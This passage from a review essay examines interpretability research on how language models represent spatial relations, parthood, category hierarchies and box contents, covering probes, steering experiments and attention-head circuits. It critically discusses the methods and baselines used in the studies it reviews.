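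PCA produces much of the improvement by itself. Any two directions have a part in common and a part in which they differ. When the differences are even slightly larger than the common parts, PCA tends to keep the differences and discard the rest. Two vectors reduced to their difference are exactly opposite. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the layer 20 score for above/below rose from 0.20 in the full space to 0.9999 after PCA, and the score for left/right rose from 0.17 to 0.98. The pairing isn't an artefact, since PCA is not given any information that "above" belongs with "below" and not with "left".

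The same gap appears in comparisons between the vector for a whole phrase and the sum of the vectors for its two parts. For the four diagonals in a plane, such as "diagonally above and to the right of", the cosine between the phrase vector and the sum averaged 0.40 in the full space and 0.99 after PCA.

Tehenan and colleagues also report that activations for the objects themselves fall in the right part of the reduced space. When they clustered these activations without using the labels, the clusters matched the true positions with a purity of 77.5%. This result is hard to assess because the paper doesn't specify which point in the text the position information comes from. Llama computes each activation only from the current token and earlier ones. At the word "cup" in "The cup is above the table", the model has not yet processed "above", so the activation can't encode where the cup is. The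 information must come from a later point in the text.

### What a perfect score establishes

The sentence already states the relation that the probe had to identify, so a program that checked for the word "above" would also score 1.00 without any network. In Li and colleagues' terms, the structure is already in the input, so the probe gives no evidence that the network learned it. The accuracy does show that the information is still available in linear form at the last object's position, several tokens after the relation word. A spatial representation would require this, but a stored trace of the word "above" would also be enough to produce it.

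The diagonal phrases have the same weakness. "Diagonally above and to the right of" contains both "above" and "right", so a mere record of which words occurred would also look like a sum of the two.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) shows how much a comparison with the words alone can change the interpretation of probe results. It tested CLIP, which matches images with captions, against a bag of words, a list of a caption's words without their order. On the paper's own measure, a linear probe for spatial relations scored 0.07 on CLIP's last layer and 0.36 on the bag of words. No CLIP layer reached the bag-of-words score, even with a non-linear probe.

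The opposite directions might also come from antonyms in text. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that antonyms usually lie close together in simple word embeddings, because sentences like "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" give both words the same neighbours. A probe can still learn opposite directions for such words, because its directions depend on what it has to tell apart. If the activations for "above" and "below" are nearly alike, the probe has to rely on the small difference between them, counting it positively for one and negatively for the other, which makes the two directions opposed. Ordinary antonymy could therefore be enough to produce the pattern.

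Tehenan and colleagues could have checked this by running the same procedure on non-spatial opposites, such as "richer than" and "poorer than", but they didn't. They did test unfamiliar objects, compare linear with non-linear probes, and repeat the geometric analysis on two smaller models. They did not run a bag-of-words baseline, probe a network with randomised layers, or test invented nouns, and they used only one sentence template. The template matters because "the cup is above the table" and "the table is below the cup" describe the same scene. A probe trained to identify the higher object should identify the cup in both sentences, and a record of the relation words alone would not be enough for that.

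### Maps and dates

The same argument arose earlier over geography and history. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics alone. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2 models. Li and colleagues doubted that the network had learned these maps itself, and researchers have since made the missing comparison.

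In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, but replaced the language model's activations with word embeddings from GloVe and similar programs. For coordinates, probes on the word embeddings reached an R² (the share of the variation that a probe explains) of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. Embeddings for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79.

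The language model was better, but mostly at putting a place in the right country. A predictor given only the country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, every representation did worse on it than guessing that continent's average. A probe that had found a proper map should do better, although extending a map to an unseen continent is hard for any simple regression.

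Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how such structure can arise from the statistics of text in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them. The researchers prove that a word-embedding model trained on such statistics will arrange the months in a circle, and they find matching shapes in large language models. The circle largely remains even without any sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season. Similar reasoning applies to years and places.

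In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) tested whether neighbouring places produce similar activations in Mistral-7B, rather than predicting coordinates. They found spatial patterns. But their prompts included the name of the province, state or country, so neighbouring places often shared a word, which alone would probably make their activations somewhat similar.

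The co-occurrence explanation doesn't carry over directly to cups and tables. Paris is always in the same place, and the words that appear near its name in text reflect that, but a model can't learn from its training text whether the cup in a new story is above the table. Tests with new arrangements instead need to rule out the possibility that the probe is only detecting the wording of the prompt.

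### Steering towards a relation

To test whether the model uses the directions, Tehenan and colleagues added each one to the activation at the last token and prompted the model to name the direction in which the object lay. An answer counted as a success if it contained the intended word. Of 600 attempts, 446 (74.3%) succeeded, but the rate varied widely between relations, as the table above shows. The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens. This doesn't fit the other results, since "behind" is a single word and failed 95 times out of 100, while "to the left of" never failed. The scores in the full space match the steering results somewhat better, since front and behind are the least opposed pair there and also the hardest to steer. The scores after PCA don't predict this difficulty.

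The perfect scores for "above", "below" and "left" are unlikely to be luck. They show that steering affects the output, but a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would also pass this test. A better test would be to steer the model towards placing the cup above the table and ask which object is lower, or where the cup is relative to a third object.

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful experiment on eleven models that accept images. They placed pictures of objects at different points of a four-by-four grid and asked questions of the same form each time, such as "Is there a dog?". To get a vector for each position, they took the activation at the object's word, subtracted that object's average over all positions, and averaged the result over many objects. The questions contained no word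 for left or right, so the vectors could not have come from such a word.

They then added these vectors to the models' activations for photographs, choosing the ones most likely to reverse the answer about left and right. The preferred answer flipped in about 64% of cases in the median model. Random vectors of the same length flipped it in 29.5%, so disturbing the activations has a sizeable effect by itself. Tehenan and colleagues did not make this comparison. The vectors also affected answers to other questions. Moving an object's vector away from a second object made "far" more likely, which a boost to "left" or "right" would not explain. This is good evidence that these models use a linear code for position, but the positions came from images.

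### Adding relations across sentences

The cup and lamp example requires adding relations from two separate sentences, which is a harder test than a diagonal phrase. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*. They generated stories with three to ten relations, such as "A is left of B", in which no sentence directly related the first object to the last. Each relation was a step of one unit, as in the worked example. They used a linear probe to predict the last object's position relative to the first. Its best R² on English stories was 0.38 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it was lower in Chinese and Arabic.

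A regression that only counted "left", "right", "above" and so on in each story might do as well as the probes. If the program that generated the stories placed each new object relative to an earlier one, chosen with equal probability, an average story had 6.5 relations, and about 2.8 of them lay on the route from the first object to the last. Since the directions were random, the regression would be expected to reach an R² of about 2.8/6.5, or 0.42. The probe results are therefore not evidence that the models had added up the right relations.

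The models' answers don't help much either. Qwen answered 49% of the English questions correctly. Llama answered only 4% correctly, although its probe result was slightly better than Qwen's. Llama's 4% is so low that it probably reflects trouble with the multiple-choice format.

An and colleagues found better causal evidence in a different task, in which models had to follow movement commands and work out the final coordinates. When they replaced the activations at layers 14 to 18 with those from another route, the answers shifted towards that route. But the two tasks shared only 12% to 18% of the relevant sparse autoencoder features, so whatever code the models use for movement is largely separate from the one for static relations.

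With suitable training, a network can learn a much clearer map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) studies several models of grid navigation. In one of them, the Foraging Model, a linear probe recovered grid coordinates with an R² of about 0.93, on two axes almost at right angles. None of the models trained differently had as clear a map. A network can also encode a map non-linearly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, for a language-model agent on an 11-by-11 grid, a non-linear probe identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, compared with only 39.1% for a linear probe.

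A model can also represent relations without coordinates. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave eleven open models pairs of statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and swapped parts of the activations between prompts. The models combined a person's name and her role in the family by addition, but they mostly stored the two relationships as separate links and joined them only when a question required it. If they treat spatial stories in the same way, the activations after the second sentence would contain "cup above table" and "lamp right of cup", but the models would work out the lamp's position relative to the table only when asked.

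### Why "in" is not a direction

"Above" depends only on the difference between two positions. The cup is above the table, in the sense of being higher, if

y_cup − y_table > 0.

Whether an object is in a container also depends on where the container's edges are, as with Olivier and Bouraoui's rectangles. No single displacement corresponds to "in", because a coin three centimetres from the centre of a purse is inside it, but the same displacement from the centre of a matchbox would put the coin outside.

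Suppose a model had a vector r_in anyway and added it like the others. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, the coin is at drawer + 2r_in. This could work, since two steps of r_in might still mean "in", just as two steps up still mean "up". But if the drawer holds a second purse, both purses are at drawer + r_in, and the coin is one r_in away from each, so addition places it in both. The same inference would be correct for height, since a lamp higher than one table is also higher than another table of the same height. For containment, r_in would record only how deeply each object is nested, not which container it is in.

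Negating the vector for "in" doesn't give a vector for "outside" either. If r_in goes from the purse to the coin, −r_in goes from the coin to the purse, which represents "contains". "Outside" is symmetric (if the coin is outside the purse, the purse is outside the coin), so a single vector for it would have to equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does. "In" and "out" are therefore not opposite vectors in the way that "left" and "right" can be, even though they are opposites in English.

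A network could still represent containment linearly in a weaker sense. It could compute by other means that the coin is in the purse and record the result along some direction, where a linear probe would detect it. Or it could store a link from the coin to the purse and another from the purse to the drawer, as Qin and colleagues found for mothers and daughters.

Adding "in" to Tehenan and colleagues' template as a seventh relation would not distinguish these possibilities. The probe would very likely reach 1.00 again, because it could detect the word "in". A more useful story would have two purses in a drawer and a coin in one of the purses, and would contain the same words whichever purse held the coin. To succeed, a probe would have to recover which purse the coin is in, which depends on how the network binds objects to their containers.

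## Part-whole relations and category membership in embedding geometry

Models might have a single direction for part-whole, the relation most easily confused with containment, even though no single direction can represent "in". Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, looked for such a direction in Llama-2's word vectors. They also asked models directly about parts, and compared the probabilities that models assign to true and false sentences about parts.

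### What counts as a part

Philosophers usually give parthood three formal properties. With P(x, y) for "x is part of y", they are:

- Reflexivity: P(x, x). Everything is part of itself, which sounds odd in English but simplifies the logic.
- Transitivity: if P(x, y) and P(y, z), then P(x, z).
- Antisymmetry: if P(x, y) and P(y, x), then x = y. Two different things can't each be part of the other.

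Proietti and Lenci write antisymmetry as P(x, y) ⇒ ¬P(y, x). That formula is asymmetry, a stronger property, and it contradicts reflexivity because it implies that nothing is part of itself. The slip doesn't affect their experiments, which involve pairs of different things, such as a wheel and a car. For such pairs, the two properties rule out the same cases.

Transitivity is less secure than the example of the spoke, the wheel and the car suggests. A branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but few people would call the branch part of the forest. Proietti and Lenci follow a 1987 classification by Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, who distinguish six types of parthood:

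- component and object (handle and cup)
- member and collection (tree and forest)
- portion and mass (slice and pie)
- stuff and object (gin and martini)
- feature and activity (paying and shopping)
- place and area (oasis and desert)

On this account, an inference is safe only when every step uses the same type of part-whole relation. A feather is a component of a wing and the wing is a component of a bird, so the feather is part of the bird. A branch is a component of a tree, but the tree is a member of a forest, so it doesn't follow that the branch is part of the forest. The linguist Alan Cruse found that such inferences can fail even for body parts. Fingers are part of the hand, but the hand is attached to the arm, and he would not call the fingers part of the arm.

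Containment is transitive here, since the branch is certainly in the forest. Chains like this one could therefore show whether a model treats parts as contents. Proietti and Lenci did not test transitivity because linguists disagree about whether part-whole relations have it. They tested only whether models reject the reversed claim.

### Questions and sentence probabilities

The word pairs came from two sources. For the McRae norms, 725 people listed properties of 541 everyday things, and answers such as "has a long tail" for "dog" supplied 998 parts of 424 objects. ConceptNet, a large database of common-sense relations, supplied 1,026 parts of 576 objects, and these parts tend to be more technical.

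Researchers asked Llama-2-7B, its chat version and GPT-4 questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?", or had them judge the same claim as a statement. After each correct answer, they tested the reversed claim, that the car is part of the wheel. They counted a pair as known only if the model got both right, because a model that always says yes would score perfectly on the true claims alone.

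The models mostly did well on the true claims but much worse when they also had to judge the swapped claims correctly. On ConceptNet, GPT-4 got both claims right for 69% of the pairs when they were phrased as questions and 66% when they were phrased as statements. The Llama models scored much lower, even though the base model's prompt included a worked example of the swap using a wing and an aeroplane.

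The 69% doesn't measure antisymmetry alone, because a model also fails a pair if it doesn't know the part, which is more likely with technical terms. Proietti and Lenci reduced this problem in a further test by having the two chat models list parts themselves and then questioning each model about its own list. Manual checks found that 92.9% of Llama's parts and 97.5% of a sample of GPT-4's were correct. GPT-4 got both claims right for 81% of its pairs as questions and 75% as statements, while Llama failed on most of its pairs. So even when GPT-4 had named a part itself, roughly one time in five it answered the questions by denying that it was a part or accepting the reverse as well. A few of the wrong parts were examples of the whole, such as Hagia Sophia and Luxor, which the models listed as parts of a temple.

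Asking a model questions also tests whether it follows instructions, so Proietti and Lenci compared sentence probabilities in the two Llama models. A pair counted as correct if "The wheel is a part of the car" was more probable than "The car is a part of the wheel". The models got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. With random objects, such as a zebra and a table, they had no consistent preference. Some of the errors may have little to do with parts. If writers start sentences with "the car" more often than with "the wheel", that raises the probability of the false sentence. Random pairs wouldn't reveal this effect because neither object is consistently the more common subject.

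### A direction for "part of"

For the geometric test, Proietti and Lenci used the vectors stored in a model's embedding and unembedding matrices. The embedding matrix turns each input token into the vector that enters the first layer. The unembedding matrix turns the last layer's activation into a score for each possible next token. Both contain one vector per token, whatever the sentence. The test has four steps:

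1. Rescale the vectors so that no dimension dominates, and average the pieces of any word that the model splits into several tokens.
2. For each pair, subtract the vector for the whole from the vector for the part, for example v(wheel) − v(car).
3. Average these differences over all pairs except the one to be tested. The result is the "part of" direction, d.
4. Take the dot product of d with the difference for the left-out pair. A high positive score means that the pair points the same way as the others.

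The method comes from Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, who tried it on 27 concepts. They reported a linear encoding for every concept except part-whole, but they had only 13 part-whole pairs, of very mixed types, while Proietti and Lenci used 1,742 pairs.

Random pairs of words scored 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The real pairs averaged between 7.6 and 10.7, depending on the model and the matrix, so they have something in common. But 27% to 31% of them did not score above zero, and only 10% to 14% scored higher than the highest-scoring random pair. When Llama had listed the parts itself, about 80% of the pairs scored above zero.

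Proietti and Lenci suspected that the average mixed several directions. They chose four classes of objects, computed a direction for each, and measured every class against every direction. The table shows the average scores for the chat model's unembedding vectors.

| Pairs tested | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
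| Parts of mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Parts of buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Parts of birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Pairs scored 32 to 44 on the direction for their own class and −2 to 9 on the others. The two highest scores across classes are between mammals and birds, probably because these animals share many parts, such as legs and tails. Proietti and Lenci conclude that the vectors contain separate directions for parts of vehicles and parts of birds, but none for parts in general. This result fails the generality test, which requires the same direction to work for unrelated objects.

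The high scores within a class also show less than they seem to. For any direction d,

d · (wheel − car) + d · (sail − boat) = d · (wheel − boat) + d · (sail − car),

because the same four vectors appear on both sides. Pairing the wheel with the boat and the sail with the car gives exactly the same average score as the true pairs. The vehicle direction points from the average vehicle to the average vehicle part, so it can separate words for vehicles from words for their parts, but it can't specify which part belongs to which vehicle. Repetition may raise the scores further. The 51 vehicle pairs involved only seven vehicles, so each vehicle's vector appears in about seven of the differences.

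The negative result holds despite this objection, because if words for parts differed consistently from words for wholes, the scores across classes would also be clearly positive. But the finding only concerns two matrices in models from 2023. Each matrix uses one vector for "wing", whether the wing belongs to a bird, an aeroplane or a hospital, and neither shows what happens in the layers between them, where the same group later looked for circuits. Proietti and Lenci suggest that text may be a poor source for parthood because people learn it through their bodies. A weak pattern in context-free word vectors is consistent with that explanation, but also with the possibility that the models represent parthood elsewhere.

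### Newer models and other layers

A probe that can use the combination of two words avoids the problem with differences. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, scored each pair of words with

score = vᵀ W u,

where v and u are the activations for the two words and W is a matrix that the probe learns for each relation. The formula multiplies every number in one activation by every number in the other, so it can favour wheel with car and sail with boat without favouring wheel with boat.

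Cao and colleagues took nouns from sentences in which annotators had marked the intended sense. The two nouns in a pair always came from different sentences, and no noun in the test data appeared in training. The probe classified each pair as one of six relations or "unrelated". Because a probe can score some points from the frequencies of the answers alone, they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, with fastText, an older word-embedding program. The first two columns give F1 scores, which combine how many cases the probe finds with how often it is right. The other two count a pair only if the probe classifies the relation correctly in both orders.

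| Second word is | F1, fastText | F1, Llama | Both orders, fastText | Both orders, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the whole (leg, body) | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| a part (body, leg) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| the broader kind (robin, bird) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| a narrower kind (bird, robin) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Llama scores higher than fastText, but its scores are still low in absolute terms. The probe recognised part-whole relations about as well as it recognised kinds, but was worse at telling which word was the part. This resembles the result with swapped questions, though the data may explain part of the gap, since it had about ten times as many pairs for kinds. The scores also come from the last layer, where a model prepares to predict the next word. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained probes throughout several models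 and found most of the information about kinds in the middle layers.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) got much better results from middle layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They used places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, arranged in chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. For each subject and level, they estimated a linear map from an item's activation to the activation for the item one level above it. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a vector for "part of Japan". They assigned each item to the group whose vector had the largest dot product with the item's activation.

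For Llama-3.1-8B, this method identified the right place 68% of the time, the right group of organisms 72%, and the right type of organisation 93%. Averaging the activations for items in the same group gave 41%, 44% and 35%. The maps also worked on new material. Sakata and colleagues estimated the map for places using data from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa. They first removed the items the model got wrong, so the scores describe how it encodes facts it knows.

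Interventions show that the model uses these vectors at least some of the time. For the prompt "Paris is part of", Sakata and colleagues subtracted the vector for France, added the one for Germany, and counted a success if Germany became more probable than France. This worked for 67% of places and 57% of organisms in Llama-3.1-8B. In the larger Qwen3-14B, the vectors assigned 80% of organisms correctly, but swapping them worked in only 12% of cases, so the information they decoded had little effect on the model's answer.

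The vectors also depended on the subject. A map estimated on one subject could often identify the right group in another, but steering with it worked much less well, and almost never for some pairs of subjects. This is consistent with Proietti and Lenci's separate directions for vehicles and birds. Sakata and colleagues nevertheless report that the sets of vectors have similar shapes. Such a match would be a second-order isomorphism, in which the pattern of relations is similar although the members are not. On a measure of difference in shape, two hierarchies were 1.88 apart on average, while a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns were 4.87 apart. Some of this gap may come from the processing, because the hierarchy vectors had gone through a learned map and been rescaled to length one, whereas the noun vectors came straight from the activations.

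The study's main limitation as evidence about parthood is that its only clear examples of parts are places, and Osaka is both part of Japan and in Japan. Pairs such as wheel and car, or branch and forest, would better distinguish parthood from containment.

### Kinds within kinds

The best-known finding about nested categories comes from a later study by Park, Choe, Veitch and Yibo Jiang. They gave each category a vector and proposed that a narrower category keeps the vector of the broader one and adds something at right angles to it. If *a* is the vector for animal, *b* what birds add and *c* what owls add, then

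bird = *a* + *b* and owl = *a* + *b* + *c*.

When *a*, *b* and *c* are all at right angles, a · bird and a · owl both equal a · a. Measuring along the animal direction therefore gives the same result for birds, owls and any other animal. Replacing the bird part with a fish part changes the kind of animal without changing the animal part. No separate step is then needed to infer that an owl is an animal. This is a free ride, like the inference from nested rectangles that the coin is in the drawer. In real models, the right angles are approximate.

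Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that this geometry needs no special mechanism for categories. They extend the argument that explained why the months form a circle. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. The quantity

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

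is zero when two words meet only as often as chance would predict, and positive when they meet more often. Word2vec gives words vectors whose dot products approximate these numbers, so the table of M values determines the geometry.

Their main assumption is that M depends only on how many steps apart two words are in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. "Tree" is one step from "plant" and two from "organism", and it appears near "plant" more often. In Wikipedia, M falls on average roughly as

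M(s) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 s),

where s is the number of steps. That gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for one step, 0.17 for two and 0.05 for three.

Seven words can form a hierarchy with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, flower and tree under plant, and bird and fish under animal. Swapping the plant and animal branches does not change any distances within the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart prove that, because of this symmetry, the main axes of the word vectors can only be of two types. Some depend only on a word's level in the hierarchy. Each of the others contrasts the two branches below one word, with positive values for one branch, negative values for the other and zero for all other words.

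They also prove that broader contrasts have larger eigenvalues, meaning that the vectors vary more along those axes. For bird against fish, the eigenvalue is the M value of a word with itself minus the value for the pair, or 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. For plants against animals, the M values between words on the same side add to the eigenvalue, while those between words on opposite sides subtract little because the words are far apart. With the fitted curve, this eigenvalue is 2.71. Only the axis on which all seven words have the same sign has a larger eigenvalue, at 3.47.

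The theory therefore predicts that the axes separate broad categories first and narrower ones later, and that word2vec has the same geometry as a language model. Nava and Wyart tested this on trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The main axes of both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the predicted axes substantially better than when the words were shuffled. Nava and Wyart then built vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated the test by Park and colleagues. The difference between a category's vector and its parent's was again nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, much as in Gemma.

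This is strong evidence that the geometry of kinds in unembedding vectors can come from word statistics. The evidence is weaker for the middle layers, where the match in Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B was above the baselines but much lower. Nava and Wyart also excluded ambiguous words, and their proofs cover word2vec, not transformer training. A network could learn this geometry from word statistics and still use it to produce answers, as the steering results with organisms suggest.

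Their theory covers only kinds, but the same reasoning may explain the result for parts. "Wheel" occurs near "car" and "feather" near "bird", so word statistics would group each pair by subject, but the counts don't show that the two pairs share a relation. One would therefore expect separate directions for vehicles and birds. The counts are also symmetric, since "wheel" is near "car" exactly as often as "car" is near "wheel". For kinds, a word's level in the tree can still indicate which of the two is broader. Parts don't form such a neat tree, because cars, bicycles and suitcases all have wheels.

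### Categories as containers

Lakoff and Johnson claim that people understand categories as containers. If a model did the same, it would represent "dog" as within "mammal" using the same structure it uses to represent a coin in a purse. The geometry that Park and colleagues describe supports nested inferences, but word counts alone can produce it, so it isn't evidence that models reuse structure in this way.

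Steering across subjects is a closer test of whether models reuse a representation of physical containment for category membership. Of the subjects Sakata and colleagues studied, places are the most like physical containers, so if models do reuse it, vectors from places should work for organisms. Steering from one subject to another generally failed, which is evidence against a shared linear code. A shared mechanism could still operate on different codes, though, and a city such as Osaka is an imperfect substitute for an object in a container. A better experiment would take vectors from stories about coins and purses and test whether they can stop a model from classifying a dog as a mammal.

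## Circuits and interventions for containment

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a relation, but not how the model gets from a sentence about a box to an answer about its contents. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on one task. The circuits in this section consist mainly of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query at the position receiving information and a key at each earlier position, and it takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

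Researchers find the important heads by patching them one at a time between two prompts with different answers. In path patching, they replace only what one head passes on to certain later heads. To check a candidate circuit's faithfulness, they switch off the other heads and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

### Choosing between "in" and "on"

In classic cognitive linguistics, the prepositions "in" and "on" express two image schemas, CONTAINMENT and SURFACE. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Cognitive Linguistics*, Proietti, Alishahi and colleagues (2026) examined the circuits of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to see whether it has developed specialised mechanisms for choosing the preposition in simple sentences about where something is.

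English word order makes such a test difficult. In "the coin is in the purse", the preposition comes before the container, so a model that predicts one token at a time must predict "in" before it reaches "purse". Proietti and colleagues therefore wrote a small dataset for a task with stranded prepositions, which come after their noun, as in "the purse that the coin is in". The model has then processed both nouns before it predicts the preposition.

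The task suits the theory, but a model could often choose correctly from the container noun alone. Purses and drawers usually go with "in", and tables and shelves with "on". A circuit that stored only these preferences would capture English usage, which doesn't always follow the geometry. Passengers are in a car but on a bus, though both vehicles enclose them. A stricter test would use one noun with both prepositions. For example, if a cat jumps after someone shuts the lid of a box, it probably ends up on the box, but if it jumps before someone shuts the lid, it is probably in the box.

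A small, well-isolated circuit would not by itself be evidence of a spatial schema either. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (2026) studied circuits for semantic roles, such as who does something and who receives it. In these circuits, 28 nodes accounted for 89% to 92% of the measured effect, so models also have compact mechanisms for linguistic structure that isn't about space. Models of different sizes shared only 24% to 51% of their components, so findings from a model as small as Llama-3.2-1B may not generalise to larger ones.

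### Finding what is in a box

In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published a dataset of questions about the contents of boxes. Each story distributes everyday objects over seven numbered boxes ("The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The arrangement is arbitrary, so knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. The model needs some way of keeping the peach with Box 1 and the apple with Box 0, which is called binding.

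Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, trace the current account of binding to a 2023 proposal by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt. They proposed that a model adds matching labels, called binding IDs, to the activations of two things that go together, such as a box and its contents. To find what is in Box 1, the model looks for the object whose label matches the box's. A 2024 study by Dai's group found that the labels reflect the order in which the text mentions the pairs.

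An order index gives an object's position in the text, not its location in the story. If the story mentions the peach before the apple instead, their indices swap, although each is still in the same box. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that models combine the order index with two other methods, one based on the names of the things and one that points directly to the answer. The order index works best near the beginning and end of a text.

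### Moving an apple to another box

Suppose a story says that the apple is in box A and the key is in box B, and that someone then moves the apple to box B. There are two different ways a model could work out that box B now holds the key and the apple. It could update a list of every box's contents after each sentence, so that by the end the list shows box A as empty and box B as holding both objects. Or it could keep no running list and gather the relevant information from the sentences only when asked what is in box B.

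Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence for the second way. They used Kim and Schuster's stories, in which instructions to put, remove or move objects follow the opening description, and worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained on computer code. They traced circuits for the opening descriptions and for "put". For "remove" and "move", they relied on probes and interventions. On their account, the example works roughly as follows, with "Box B contains the" as the question:

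1. In the opening description, heads in early layers link each object to its box. At the letter "B", for instance, they pick up the position of "key" in the text.
2. In the move sentence, the model marks "apple" with a tag for removal and also links it to box B.
3. When "B" appears in the question, heads in middle layers look back at the earlier mentions of box B and retrieve the positions of the objects linked to it.
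4. Other heads bring these positions to the last token, "the". They carry the positions and not the words themselves.
5. Heads in later layers use the positions to find "key" and "apple" in the text and make those words more likely as the answer.

The removal tag attaches to the apple in general, not to the apple's place in box A. The tag helps keep "apple" out of answers about box A, but when the question is about box B, the apple's new link to that box has to outweigh the tag, or the model would wrongly leave the apple out there too.

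Tang and colleagues looked for a running list by training 100 probes, one for each possible object, to identify the box that held it. At the last token, these probes correctly located fewer than 30% of the objects in the story, compared with about 12% by guessing. A second set of probes only had to detect whether an object was in the box named in the question. They were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Results were worse at other positions, including the full stop after the last instruction.

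After reading the question, the model seems to have handled all the relevant sentences in parallel. If it had worked through the changes one layer after another, earlier states of the box should have been easiest to decode in earlier layers, but they weren't.

These results rule out a single compact list that a linear probe can read. The model could still keep a record of the scene in another form, because a transformer can attend to all its earlier tokens and doesn't have to fit a story into one activation. But Tang and colleagues also did not find updated contents at the instruction tokens, where a more scattered record would probably be. The pattern resembles what Qin and colleagues found for mothers and daughters.

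### Different heads with the same function

Tang and colleagues also compared the circuit for objects in the opening description with the circuit for objects that someone puts in later. They measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in the smaller circuit.

The two circuits shared a fair number of the heads that retrieve the answer at the last token, but hardly any of the early heads that link an object to its box. Yet these early heads were the most interchangeable when Tang and colleagues transplanted the outputs of one group of heads at a time from one circuit to the other. The model has two largely separate sets of heads that perform the same function. The circuits also passed on positions through much the same part of the activation space.

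Little overlap between the circuits for "in" and "on" would not prove that the model has two distinct schemas, since different heads can perform the same function. A large overlap would also be ambiguous, because both tasks require the model to find the nouns and predict a preposition.

### What happens when something is removed

The removal tag explains some surprising mistakes. When a story contained an instruction to remove an object, CodeLlama-13B ranked that object lower as an answer, even if the question was about a different box. This causes no mistakes in Kim and Schuster's stories because no story has two objects of the same kind, so a jar removed from one box can't also be in another.

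To locate the tag, Tang and colleagues trained 700 probes, one for every combination of object and box, to detect whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been removed from it. The probes worked at the object's token and even better at the box's. But erasing the information at the object's token brought the removed object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box's token did not. This is a small, real example of the unused world model that Li and colleagues imagined, because the better record, which was at the box's token and specified the box, had no detectable effect on the answer.

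If the tag does not depend on the box, the models should make errors on certain stories. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories of each of three types and counted how often the models wrongly left out an object.

| Story | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in box 3. Remove the hat from box 0. | What is in box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in box 0 and another in box 3. Remove the pill from box 0. | What is in box 3? | 56% | 27% |
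| The peach is in box 1. Remove it, then put it in box 0. | What is in box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat stories are the least convincing, because the instruction makes no sense as written and a person, too, might assume the speaker meant box 3. The pill stories don't have this problem. Taking a pill out of one box doesn't move the pill in another box. This is one of the most basic facts about containers, and CodeLlama-13B got it wrong more than half the time.

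Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in nearly three quarters of the failures, so the tag was a main cause. Erasing it restored the peach in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right, which erasing a tag doesn't help with.

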